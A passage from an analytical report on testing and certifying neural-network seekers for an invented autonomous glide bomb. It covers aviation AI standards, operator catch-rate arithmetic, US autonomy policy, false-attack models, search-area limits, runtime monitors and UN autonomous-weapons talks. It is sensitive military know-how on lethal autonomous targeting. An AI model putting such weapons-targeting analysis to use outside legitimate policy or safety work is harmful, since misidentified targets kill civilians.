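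The first issue of the standard will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will apply only up to level C, the middle of the five levels, so developers will not be able to use it for functions rated A or B in the safety assessment. It also leaves out information security, which would be a serious omission for a weapon.

European rules are at a similar stage. Concept Paper Issue 2 (EASA, March 2024) gives guidance for systems that assist people (level 1) or work with them under their oversight (level 2). The agency says the paper is not yet definitive guidance. It also observed that some applicants were moving towards knowledge-based AI, which relies on explicit rules and logic, because of aviation's high safety standards. For a seeker, that would mean going back towards the older, rule-based design.

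In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes a plan for a second proposal in 2026, which would bring the framework into the rules for particular fields. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) lists the first proposal among its recent work but not the second. It also lists a draft Issue 3 of the concept paper, from June 2026, which extends the guidance to level 3. This level covers systems that may act with little or no human intervention in real time, and would include a seeker that attacks by itself.

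The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a 31-page roadmap in 2024. Unlike EASA's, it gives no dates (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*). *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* (Military & Aerospace Electronics) quotes the agency's plan to gain experience on experimental aircraft and small drones, which do not need to be as safe as scheduled airliners.

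PilotEye, a Daedalean system that uses cameras and a neural network to spot other aircraft, is the product closest to approval. Its schedule has slipped repeatedly. Daedalean once planned to certify its traffic detection in 2023. Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* gives a later forecast of the end of 2024 or early 2025. In June 2025 the company was still working with both regulators towards a level C approval, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025). In October 2025, AOPA, an American pilots' association, reported that neither PilotEye nor any other safety-critical AI had been certified for civil aviation.

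A weapons authority therefore cannot cite a civil approval as proof that learning assurance works. The W-shaped process is carefully reasoned, and developers have tried it on several applications, but no learned vision system built with it has years of safe service. The regulator developed the process with a company that hoped to sell such a system, which was probably the quickest way to get realistic examples but is also a reason to want independent trials.

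### A vehicle detector and a refuelling drone

The attempt most relevant to seekers is *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). It takes as its example Air Sight, an experimental detector that classifies military and civilian vehicles for the crews of surveillance aircraft. The team combined automated tests with manual reviews, scored each activity out of 100 and added up the weighted results:

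| Process | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 0.30 |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 0.35 |
| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 0.20 |
| Configuration management | 61.5 | 0.15 |
| Total | 74.7 | 1.00 |

A total between 70 and 80 counts as "moderate assurance", and the team concluded that Air Sight met the criteria for level D, the second lowest. The separate scores are informative and show, for example, that the project had no structured way to handle updates after certification. The total is much less useful, because good paperwork can offset bad performance. The detector's accuracy tests scored 95 but make up only a quarter of the verification score. If they had scored 45, the total would have been 70.3, still "moderate assurance".

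The choice of level is even more important for weapons. Level D means that a software failure has only a minor effect on the aircraft, so a detector that misclassifies a farm truck as a tank counts as low-risk. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that the detector's output might influence tactical decisions, but the level does not reflect the danger to the truck driver. A weapons authority that borrowed the levels would have to redefine them to cover harm to people on the ground.

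Lyon (2022), in *An Introduction to Framework Adaptations for Additional Assurance*, studied the problem for US naval aviation when the Pentagon had not yet adapted its airworthiness policy to neural networks. Lyon argued that traditional testing would cost too much, take too long and still give an incomplete picture of what a network could do. The study uses the example of an unmanned aircraft that refuels in flight and matches the steps of the W to the milestones of a US acquisition programme, so that managers would know when to ask for evidence about data and training. Testing would begin with mathematical analysis and simulators, then move to the laboratory and a substitute aircraft.

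This was a plan for later tests, so it contains no results. Refuelling is also a much easier case than attack, because the operators of both aircraft want the network to succeed and the Navy can photograph its own refuelling equipment as often as it likes.

### Retraining and requalification

Daedalean, the standards committee and the Air Sight team all work with frozen models, whose weights do not change in service. A network that kept learning would soon differ from the one that passed the tests. The FAA has suggested that systems that keep learning may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification.

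Developers can still release a new frozen version. Suppose the glide bomb's team adds images of 40 new trucks and retrains the network, keeping its structure the same:

| Evidence | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Requirements and operating conditions | Still valid if unchanged |
| Checks on the old images and labels | Still valid, but the new images need the same checks |
| Running time and memory use | Probably still valid, with a short confirming test |
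| Accuracy on the test set | The team has to run the test again |
| Analysis of failures | The team has to repeat it, because the new network may fail on different trucks |
| Accuracy after conversion to the bomb's processor | The team has to measure it again |

Rerunning a test is easy, but the test images become less useful each time the team reuses them. If the team tries 20 versions on the same 100,000 images and keeps the best, M in the bound rises from 1 to 20 and the margin grows only slightly, from 0.39% to 0.55%. This calculation assumes that nobody used the test results to design the next version. Once developers look at the failures and collect images to fix them, the bound no longer applies, and the team needs new test images. At a limit of 0.1%, each new set would have to contain at least 2,995 trucks.

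Air Sight's recertification rules show how hard it is to tell when an update is overdue. One rule requires recertification when the distribution of the data changes by more than 30%. In the earlier harvester example, less than 10% of the mix of vehicles changed, but the misidentification rate rose twentyfold, so a 30% threshold applied to the overall mix would not have triggered recertification.

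In wartime the pressure to update is much greater. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, say that armed forces buy equipment over decades but need to change its AI models within days or hours. They propose incremental certification, which would reassess only what an update affects, and want it demonstrated between 2027 and 2029. Incremental certification suits software made of separate parts better than a neural network, in which retraining can alter every weight.

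Some urgent changes do not require retraining. If reports from the field suggest that the bomb is attacking trucks, engineers can raise the attack threshold from 0.8 to 0.9. The new version can attack only objects that the old one would have attacked in the same view, so the old limit on misidentification in those views still holds. The team has to recalculate only the detection rate, which will probably fall. A programme could approve this kind of change in advance and reserve full requalification for new weights.

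### From airliners to weapons

Civil learning assurance relies on a mostly cooperative environment. Runways stay where the charts show them, pilots of other aircraft want to be seen, and developers can film the same airports their customers will use. If the system fails, a pilot can usually look out of the window. Daedalean's plans put landing guidance at level C when it only advises a pilot, and at the stricter level B when it controls the aircraft in an emergency. ARP6983 will not cover level B. A seeker that decides by itself whether to attack would also be above level C on any comparable scale.

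An enemy can also deliberately change the data, for example by adding screens to its tanks, so a data set that represented the tanks in spring may no longer do so in autumn. Sofia and colleagues argue more generally that civil methods still need validation against an adversary before armed forces can rely on them.

The objection applies mainly to detecting tanks, though. Farmers do not disguise their trucks as tanks, and real trucks are easy to obtain. The misidentification requirement is therefore closer to the civil case, and the steps on data collection, labelling and independent review should transfer fairly well. They would transfer less well if the enemy began to carry troops in farm trucks and the customer added some trucks to the attack list.

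The technology has already begun to move towards weapons. Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026 for 180 million Swiss francs, and says that Daedalean will continue its civil work (Destinus, 2026). *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (ASDNews, 2026) reports that Destinus's chief executive named interceptors, cruise missiles and drones as platforms that will benefit. *Drone Developer Destinus Acquires AI Pioneer Daedalean* (Alcock, 2025) describes the company's earlier plans for object detection and classification. Daedalean's engineers, who helped to write the W-shaped process, may be the first to find out how much of it a weapons authority will accept.

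## Trials with a human decision: aided and automatic target recognition

Suppose the invented glide bomb gains a data link. Whenever its network classifies an object as a tank, the bomb sends an image to an operator and attacks only if the operator agrees. The customer wants the bomb and the operator together to attack no more than 1% of the trucks they encounter. Testers now have to measure both how often the network mistakes a truck for a tank and how often the operator notices the mistake.

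### The arithmetic of a human check

Let q be the network's misidentification rate and c the catch rate, which is the share of the network's misidentifications that the operator rejects:

share of trucks attacked = q × (1 − c)

If q is 5% and c is 80%, the result is 1%. The team then only has to show that the network's rate is below 5%, which takes 59 error-free trials at 95% confidence instead of 299. The saving depends heavily on the catch rate:

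| Catch rate | Trucks attacked if the network's rate is 5% | Network rate that keeps the total at 1% | Error-free network trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operator | 5% | 1% | 299 |
| 20% | 4% | 1.25% | 239 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 2% | 149 |
| 80% | 1% | 5% | 59 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 10% | 29 |

The catch rate also needs evidence, which the 59 trials don't provide because the network made no errors for the operator to catch. By the same zero-error formula, operators would have to catch 14 out of 14 network errors to show a catch rate above 80%. A network with a true error rate of 5% would make 14 errors in about 280 trucks, so most of the reduction in trials disappears.

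The team could instead test the network and the operator together on 299 trucks. If they attacked none, that would establish the 1% limit without a separate figure for the catch rate. If the network's error rate were 5%, the operator would see about 15 errors, roughly as many as before.

Testing the parts separately saves work only if the team already has a stock of network errors, perhaps from captive flights or a deliberate search. Those errors must resemble the ones the fielded network will make. Errors from an earlier version may be cruder and easier for operators to spot. To be 95% confident in both bounds at once, the team also needs more trials of each part: 72 of the network with no errors, and 17 of the operator with every error caught. An operator with a true catch rate of 90% would catch all 17 errors only 17% of the time.

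Adding an operator makes the detection requirement harder to meet, because the operator will also reject some real tanks. If the network detects 90% of tanks and the operator wrongly rejects a tenth of those, the bomb attacks only 81%. If the customer requires 90%, the network would have to detect every tank.

### When the operator and the network make the same mistakes

Testing operators on ordinary pictures of trucks gives the wrong catch rate if the trucks that fool the network also fool people. In the invented example below, 100 of 1,000 trucks look like tanks in the image, perhaps because they carry long pipes or stand half-hidden behind a wall.

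| | Ordinary trucks | Trucks that look like tanks | All trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Classified as tanks by the network | 6 | 44 | 50 |
| Share that operators would reject | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Network errors that operators would catch | 5.4 | 4.4 | 9.8 |

The operators recognise 82% of all trucks but catch only about 20% of the network's errors, so the bomb attacks 4% of trucks, four times the limit. An estimate from tests on ordinary pictures would have been below 1%.

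The operator and the network may not receive the same images. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a recogniser might receive 120 frames a second at 14 bits a pixel, while the person watches 30 frames a second at 8 bits. This difference could make their errors less alike, but it gives the operator less information. Fourteen bits can encode 16,384 levels of brightness but eight bits only 256, so if the display covers the sensor's full range, every 64 levels merge into one, and a slightly warm engine might no longer stand out from its background.

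Training labels can also lead the network and the operator to make the same mistakes. According to the same chapter, the "truth" in a labelled image is expert opinion. If analysts labelled a blurred truck as a tank, the network may learn that mistake, and an operator who learned recognition from similar images may repeat it.

Experiments on shooting decisions suggest that people do worst with misleading objects. In a simulation by Bryant and Smith, participants played a soldier on foot who had to shoot only enemies. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of Canadian defence research, reports that they shot more friends when a friend might have a conspicuous feature normally associated with the enemy. When the enemy's appearance was uncertain, they shot fewer enemies but no more friends. The participants judged people, not vehicles, but a farm truck with a tank-like outline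 presents the same kind of difficulty.

### How soldiers use an imperfect aid

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied reliance on an aid that identifies friendly soldiers. A device on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet returns a signal. If no signal returns, the person may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder.

Suppose a soldier meets equal numbers of friends and enemies, and no civilians. If 90% of the friends' transponders work, 91% of the people who do not answer are enemies, but if only 60% work, 71% are. A soldier who overestimates how reliably the transponders work will therefore shoot too readily.

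The researchers measured how often participants shot enemies and how often they shot friends to judge whether they relied on the aid too much or too little. They then compared each participant's willingness to shoot with the best possible level for that aid. Bryant reports that participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability. They tended to trust an aid they believed to be reliable, and to rely on an aid they trusted. When the researchers told them the true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate.

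Bryant gives the direction of these effects but no error rates, so a weapons programme could not derive a catch rate from the results. The experiments do show that an operator's performance can change with what the operator knows about the aid, even if the aid stays the same. A catch rate measured with well-informed operators might therefore not hold for a crew that had heard only that the new seeker was excellent.

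Expectations also affect what people report. Famewo, Zobarich and Bruyn Martin had 28 Canadian reservists patrol a simulated village in four blocks of 12 encounters. Before some blocks, written instructions warned of a general threat. The warning made participants more likely to report an enemy but did not significantly improve their recognition of actual enemies. They also misidentified friends and neutrals slightly more often, though this effect was marginal. A network's "tank" label is a more specific warning than these instructions, so its effect on operators would need its own test.

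The aid's apparent confidence can also influence whether people follow its advice. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) gave 41 participants advice from an imperfect aid during a target detection task. They varied the aid's expertise (expert or novice) and its confidence, and participants were more willing to follow a highly confident expert.

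A neural classifier's confidence score is not always a reliable guide to its accuracy, because it can be high for a vehicle unlike any in the training set. Showing the score could therefore discourage the operator from questioning the classifier when it misidentifies such a vehicle. Testers could check this by showing some operators the score and others only the image, then comparing how often each group catches the errors.

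A better network could even lead to more attacks on trucks. As an invented example, suppose developers cut its misidentification rate from 5% to 2%, but operators' catch rate falls from 80% to 40% because they trust it more. The share of trucks attacked would rise from 1% to 1.2%. A programme should therefore measure the catch rate again after it retrains the network, even if the new version is more accurate.

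### Approving an attack and stopping one

Time also limits the operator's check. Suppose the bomb carried an infrared camera and flew at 200 metres a second. A truck might cover 200 pixels at 2 kilometres, ten seconds before impact, and 800 pixels at 1 kilometre, five seconds before impact. If the data link took one second to send the 1-kilometre image and another to return the answer, the operator would have three seconds to decide.

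If time runs out before the operator decides, the outcome depends on whether the attack needs the operator's approval or proceeds unless the operator stops it. Suppose operators decide in time in 60% of cases. When they do, they reject 80% of misidentified trucks and approve 90% of real tanks. The network's detection rate is still 90% and its misidentification rate 5%.

| Operator's role | Trucks attacked | Tanks attacked |
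|---|---|---|
| Must approve the attack | 0.6% | 49% |
| Can stop the attack | 2.6% | 85% |

The first arrangement meets the limit for trucks but misses half the tanks, while the second finds most of the tanks but attacks more than four times as many trucks. A commander under pressure would have a strong reason to prefer the second, so a catch rate measured with unlimited time is of little use for judging either arrangement.

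American doctrine may be moving in that direction. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had approved revised targeting guidance in April without announcing it. The guidance describes current practice as a person initiating actions, and envisions systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". According to the guidance, the speed of future warfare may also require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

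A weapon that needs an operator's approval for each attack calls for different trials than one the operator only monitors. When approval is required, testers can count a late answer as a missed tank. When the operator only monitors, a late answer about a truck lets the weapon attack it, so testers have to include realistic delays and workloads. Supervision alone did not prevent Patriot missile batteries from shooting down allied aircraft in 2003.

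### Restoring the check

Supporters of aided recognition can reply that these are faults of bad displays, poor training and rushed procedures, all of which a programme can correct. The Canadian work supports the point about displays, because changing the display helped participants without making the aid more accurate. In an experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, participants told friends from enemies better when a symbol faded as the aid's reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the aid's answer with its reliability than when it showed the two separately.

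An analysis of the identification task supports training less directly. According to Bryant, it found that knowledge of the enemy, the terrain and the local culture was a primary contributor to success. Existing aids did nothing to help soldiers acquire this knowledge. An operator who knows that local farmers carry irrigation pipes in August could catch an error that the network could not avoid. But the finding comes from breaking the task into steps, so a programme can't use it to estimate how much a week of training would raise the catch rate.

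Displaying the aid's reliability to operators works only if someone knows the true figure. For the transponder, engineers can count how often working and broken units reply. A neural classifier's reliability can change sharply with the scene, as Shaya's tests showed. A display that still showed "97% reliable" over a new town would mislead operators about how much to trust the aid. They would need a figure for the current conditions, and perhaps nobody has measured it.

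A rule-based seeker makes the operator's task easier because it can report the measurements behind its decision, such as the object's length. An operator can compare the length with the image and might notice that the seeker has measured a truck together with its trailer. Crews can also learn which ordinary objects satisfy the rules. A neural classifier gives a label, a score and perhaps a map of the pixels that influenced the result, and Bauer and colleagues showed how unreliable such maps can be.

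A second source of information would help with either kind of seeker. If a drone shows the operator the same vehicle in daylight from another angle, a fault in the bomb's image no longer affects both the seeker's judgement and the operator's. The programme would then have to include the drone in its trials, because the catch rate would apply only to crews that had one.

A trial also has to separate the operator's own skill from the effect of the aid. Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) used a suitable design in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, in which 28 soldiers detected and identified simulated people in a virtual environment with and without an automatic detector. The detector was more likely to pick out one kind of person than another, so its mark could be an unintended hint about identity. With the glide bomb, the operator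 can infer from even a plain box around a vehicle that the network has classified it as a tank.

For the bomb, the team could mix known network errors with real tanks and give operators the same images, workload and time they would have in combat. The errors should come from many different trucks. The test should also include many operators, because one person who catches 14 errors demonstrates only that person's catch rate.

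### The semi-autonomous label

American policy relaxes its approval process for some weapons because of the operator's role. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

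Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. The glide bomb would be exempt if the operator had to approve every target. If it also had a setting that let it attack when the operator didn't respond, it would need the officials' approval, because the directive's exceptions for supervised autonomous weapons cover only defensive uses.

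The exemption changes who has to approve the weapon. It sets neither a minimum catch rate nor the number of machine trials an operator can replace. Before a reviewed weapon is fielded, senior officials must verify that its training, procedures and displays "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. Exempt weapons still need realistic testing and understandable controls, but they do not need this check. A weapon can therefore depend on its operator for safety without senior officials verifying that this safeguard works.

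Breaking Defense (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. The outlet suggests that either no proposed programme had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. The categories also remain in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap.

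The three levels in European civil aviation also depend on the human role, but EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* calls for learning assurance even at level 1, where the system only assists people. It also has a chapter on human factors, which covers how a system explains its output during use and how people interact with it and manage its errors. Under this approach, relying on a person adds to the evidence needed. In its testing guidebook, the Department of Defense similarly considers early tests of human-machine teaming and "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches a system's real reliability, critical to avoiding costly rework.

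Renaming a seeker from "automatic" to "aided" does not change q or c. An authority should accept 59 network trials instead of 299 only if the programme has demonstrated the 80% catch rate with the fielded display, crews and time limits. If the programme has demonstrated only 20%, the authority should require 239 trials.

The label "semi-autonomous" is least informative for weapons that find their target after launch. The directive classes "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. A selected group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not tanks in general. A crew could therefore pick out a formation and release the glide bomb with its data link switched off, and the weapon would still count as semi-autonomous.

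Nobody would see the bomb's final choice of target, so the catch rate for a truck parked among the tanks would be zero. Testers would again need to run all 299 trials of the network to show that the bomb attacks no more than 1% of the trucks it examines.

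## Limiting area, time and target class when the classifier is not certified

An air force might want to use the glide bomb before its network has passed all 299 trials. It could argue that the bomb will do little harm if it searches a small area for a short time, with few civilian vehicles around. The network may still make mistakes, but these limits are meant to leave few opportunities for them.

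### The false-attack model

Researchers developed a simple model of this risk for wide-area search munitions, small weapons that fly over an area and attack the first object they accept. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, multiplies three numbers: the confusers per square kilometre (d), the misidentification rate (q) and the area searched in square kilometres (A). The product is the average number of false targets that the seeker would report if it kept flying without attacking. If the confusers lie scattered at random, the chance that it reports none is exp(−dqA), so:

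chance of at least one false attack = 1 − exp(−d × q × A)

With 0.5 confusers per square kilometre and a misidentification rate of 2%, a search of 100 square kilometres encounters about 50 confusers and has a 63% chance of ending in a false attack. A search of 5 square kilometres encounters two or three and has about a 5% chance. The table keeps the rate at 2%.

| Confusers per km² | 1 km² searched | 5 km² searched | 100 km² searched |
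|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 5% | 63% |
| 5 | 10% | 39% | over 99% |
| 50 | 63% | 99% | over 99% |

The farmland in the earlier false-alarm example had 50 trucks and tractors per square kilometre. To keep the risk there at 5%, the air force would have to confine the bomb to a square about 220 metres on a side.

Jacques was mainly interested in how false attacks affect the munition's chance of success, since a munition that attacks a truck can no longer attack a tank. A munition searching 50 square kilometres for a single target might have an 80% chance of recognising it and an 80% chance of then killing it. Its chance of success is 62% if it makes 0.001 false attacks per square kilometre, but only 13% at a rate of 0.1. Commanders therefore have a military reason, as well as a humanitarian one, to keep search areas small.

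When a real target is present, the formula overstates the risk of a false attack, because the munition may attack the target first. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) gives an example with one target and an average of 25 false targets. At the threshold that maximizes the chance of hitting the target, the chance of a false attack is 32%, while the formula gives 47%. If the target has left before the munition arrives, the chance of a false attack rises to 47%.

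Kish and colleagues let the mission planner set a maximum risk of false attack. In their example, a 20% limit reduces the chance of attacking the target only from 54% to 48%. They also tried changing the threshold during the flight. Without a limit, the best plan makes the munition steadily less selective, because a munition that finds nothing is wasted, and they call the last stage a "go for broke" tactic. In their example, a changing threshold performed at most 3.4% better than a fixed one, so an authority would lose little by forbidding changes during flight.

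### How much area a test can support

An authority can also use the formula to decide how large an area a partly tested seeker may search. Suppose the authority accepts a 5% risk of a false attack per bomb, and there are 0.5 confusers per square kilometre. For the misidentification rate, it uses the upper bound from an error-free test at 95% confidence.

| Error-free trials | Bound on misidentification rate | Largest search area |
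|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.1 km² |
| 29 | 10% | 1 km² |
| 149 | 2% | 5 km² |
| 299 | 1% | 10 km² |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 103 km² |

With ten times as many trials, the authority can let the bomb search roughly ten times the area. If there have been no trials, the authority has to assume that the bomb will attack any vehicle it sees, and can let it search only a square 320 metres on a side. A commander who can locate a tank that precisely has much less need for a weapon that searches, so containment can replace testing most easily in the cases where automatic recognition is least useful.

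Limiting the risk from each bomb also does not limit the total harm. If the air force drops 1,000 bombs, each with a 5% risk of a false attack, it should expect about 50 false attacks. It would also need to limit the number of bombs.

### When the assumptions fail

To use the model, somebody must know how many confusers are in the area. Kish and colleagues write that planners can get all the figures they need from the sensor's specification and from intelligence on the enemy's order of battle, the list of its units and equipment. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, likewise takes the density of false targets from "readily available battlespace intelligence". But an order of battle does not list farmers' tractors, so somebody would have to count those separately.

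The count can also go out of date. If surveyors found 0.5 vehicles per square kilometre in April and the August harvest brings out ten times as many, the risk over 5 square kilometres rises from 5% to 39%. Jacques notes that the false-attack rate depends on the terrain as well as the seeker, and would be much lower for a missile launcher in the desert than for a command van near a motorway junction. He therefore recommends checking how the results change when the density or the misidentification rate changes.

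Vehicles also travel in groups, which the model leaves out. If 60 tractors and trucks carrying refugees enter the 5-square-kilometre area along a road, the chance of at least one false attack is 70%. If such a column passed through on one day in 24, and the area was otherwise empty, the average would still be 2.5 vehicles, but the average risk would be only 3%, lower than the model's 5%. But people flee because of fighting, so the column is most likely to be there when the air force wants to drop the bomb.

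The misidentification rate may also change in the new area. Shaya's networks lost most of their accuracy on unfamiliar scenes. If the bomb's rate rose from 2% to 20% over unfamiliar ground, the risk would reach 39% even with the same number of vehicles.

Several munitions may also make the same mistake. In an example from Jacques, a seeker misidentifies three kinds of non-target 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, for an average of 10%. Once one munition has misidentified an object, a second has a 14.5% chance of doing so, because the object probably belongs to one of the more confusing kinds. A rule that two munitions must agree before attacking would still allow attacks on 1.45% of non-targets, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Two bombs with the same network and nearly the same view would probably make the same mistakes much more often. Jacques suggests sending munitions along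 different paths to reduce these shared errors.

For the glide bomb, a time limit is mostly another way to limit area. A bomb that scans a strip 500 metres wide at 200 metres a second covers 5 square kilometres in 50 seconds. Time matters separately for a drone that circles over one place, because traffic keeps arriving. If 30 vehicles an hour drove through the same 5 square kilometres, the drone would encounter about five vehicles in the first five minutes and 32 or 33 in an hour. The risk would rise from about 10% to 48%, even if the drone had only one chance to misidentify each vehicle. In practice it would see many of them repeatedly, from different angles.

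### Older weapons that relied on limits

Armed forces have long used limits of this kind for weapons that recognise targets poorly or not at all. A naval contact mine explodes against any ship that hits it, so its false-positive rate is effectively 100%. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines therefore set rules on time and place. Unanchored mines had to become harmless within an hour after the layer lost control of them. States that stopped watching a minefield had to announce the danger zone as soon as military needs allowed.

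A 1996 protocol on landmines sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With a backup that deactivates the rest, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Engineers can test a timer against these limits without assessing what the mine can recognise.

Anti-ship missiles combine a seeker with a limit on where it looks. A crew launching a Harpoon missile, for example, can set where its radar switches on, so that the missile ignores ships it passes before that point. Governments can also try to reduce the number of confusers. Britain declared an exclusion zone of 200 nautical miles around the Falkland Islands in 1982 and warned ships and aircraft to stay out. Such a warning works only if crews receive and obey it.

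The naval shell that could default to targeting any man-made object relied even more on location, and SADARM's submunitions relied on self-destruction. A limit on area also depends on delivering the weapon to the right place, as SADARM's trouble with wind showed.

### The directive, the Red Cross and the UN talks

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. The department's February 2025 guidebook mentions only the time frame in its summary of this clause, so a test team that relied on the summary might overlook the geographic limit.

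The clause sets no maximum time or area. A commander who intended the glide bomb to search 100 square kilometres would comply with it, even if the risk of a false attack was 63%. With the data link switched off, the bomb could not request further input, so it would have to end its search at the boundary.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called in 2021 for stricter international limits on autonomous weapons' target types, duration, geographical scope and scale of use. It also suggested using them only where no civilians are present. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users probably will not know "who or what will be struck, or when and where". A boundary and a timer limit where and when the glide bomb can strike, but what it strikes still depends on the classifier.

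The ICRC (2026) also proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature. A farm truck can become a military objective if soldiers use it, but it is not one by nature, so under this proposal an air force could not add farm trucks to the bomb's attack list.

States have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) describes an early agreement among the treaty's expert group that states should limit target types, duration and the scope of operations. The group's later draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), adds a limit on the number of engagements a weapon may undertake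 by itself. The stated purpose is to let the people responsible anticipate and control the weapon's effects.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). The report contains a set of elements for a possible agreement. The ICRC had welcomed a draft of these elements as reflecting areas of convergence in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). But Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

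The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that countries gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

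About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions under the treaty need consensus, so any one of these three could block a binding text. In October, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee. For now, the limits on a weapon like the glide bomb come from national policy and the general laws of war.

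After the conference, the ICRC again called for a ban on "unpredictable" autonomous weapons. Such a ban could affect neural seekers, since the Department of Defense lists unpredictable outputs among the problems of machine learning. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that a small search area makes the bomb's effects predictable enough in an empty desert, even if nobody can predict each decision. The argument is much weaker if the area contains both tanks and farm trucks, because the user still cannot tell which the bomb will hit.

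### Enforcing limits with a runtime monitor

A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler component that checks a system during use and blocks or replaces unsafe outputs. The February guidebook describes a switching architecture in which a neural network runs beside a less capable but more dependable alternative. A decision module selects which output to use for each input. It might test whether the image is unlike those in training, or whether a tiny change to it would alter the network's output.

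For the glide bomb, the alternative could be a rule-based recogniser or a refusal to attack. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) describes a monitor as a deterministic "wrapper" that can guide a system to a fail-safe condition. A test aircraft might return to base, but a falling bomb has fewer options. It could leave its warhead unarmed and steer towards empty ground, if any is within reach.

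The bomb could carry several monitors, and each would need different evidence:

| Monitor | What it compares | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Target's position with the permitted area | Accuracy of navigation and target location, including under jamming |
| Timer | Time since release with the limit | Bench tests of the clock and cut-off |
| Size rule | Object's length with fixed limits | Errors in the radar's length measurements |
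| Unfamiliar-image check | Image with the training images | Trials on unfamiliar vehicles and scenes |

The boundary monitor has to check the target's position, because a bomb inside the permitted area can detect a tractor outside it. The monitor also needs accurate navigation. If jamming shifts the bomb's estimated position by 300 metres, a village 200 metres outside the boundary may appear to be inside.

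The unfamiliar-image check is much harder to verify. Suppose it blocks 80% of the network's misidentifications. The misidentification rate then falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the area the bomb can search at a 5% risk grows from 5 to about 26 square kilometres. But the team would have to show that the check blocks 80%, just as it had to measure an operator's catch rate. A truck that the network misidentifies as a tank may also pass the check as a familiar image.

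The Department of Defense warns that a monitored system can fail in new ways, and that its worst-case behaviour may be harder to verify than that of the network alone. According to the February guidebook, testers have to establish that:

- the monitor can tell in real time when the network is dependable;
- the system switches to the alternative and back quickly and reliably;
- the alternative performs the mission adequately;
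- the components do not interact in harmful ways;
- the whole arrangement works with the available power and cooling.

In its September guidebook, the department adds that defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge, and that monitoring uses computing power. These warnings apply much more to the unfamiliar-image check than to a timer, but even a perfect timer is useless if its stop command arrives too late or the steering software does not act on it.

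### Can containment replace certification?

One argument for containment is that the limits on area and time do not depend on the neural network. If the boundary and timer work, the bomb cannot attack a truck outside the permitted area, even if the network classifies every vehicle as a tank. Engineers can verify the boundary and timer by conventional methods, and the evidence remains valid after they retrain the network if the rest of the weapon stays the same.

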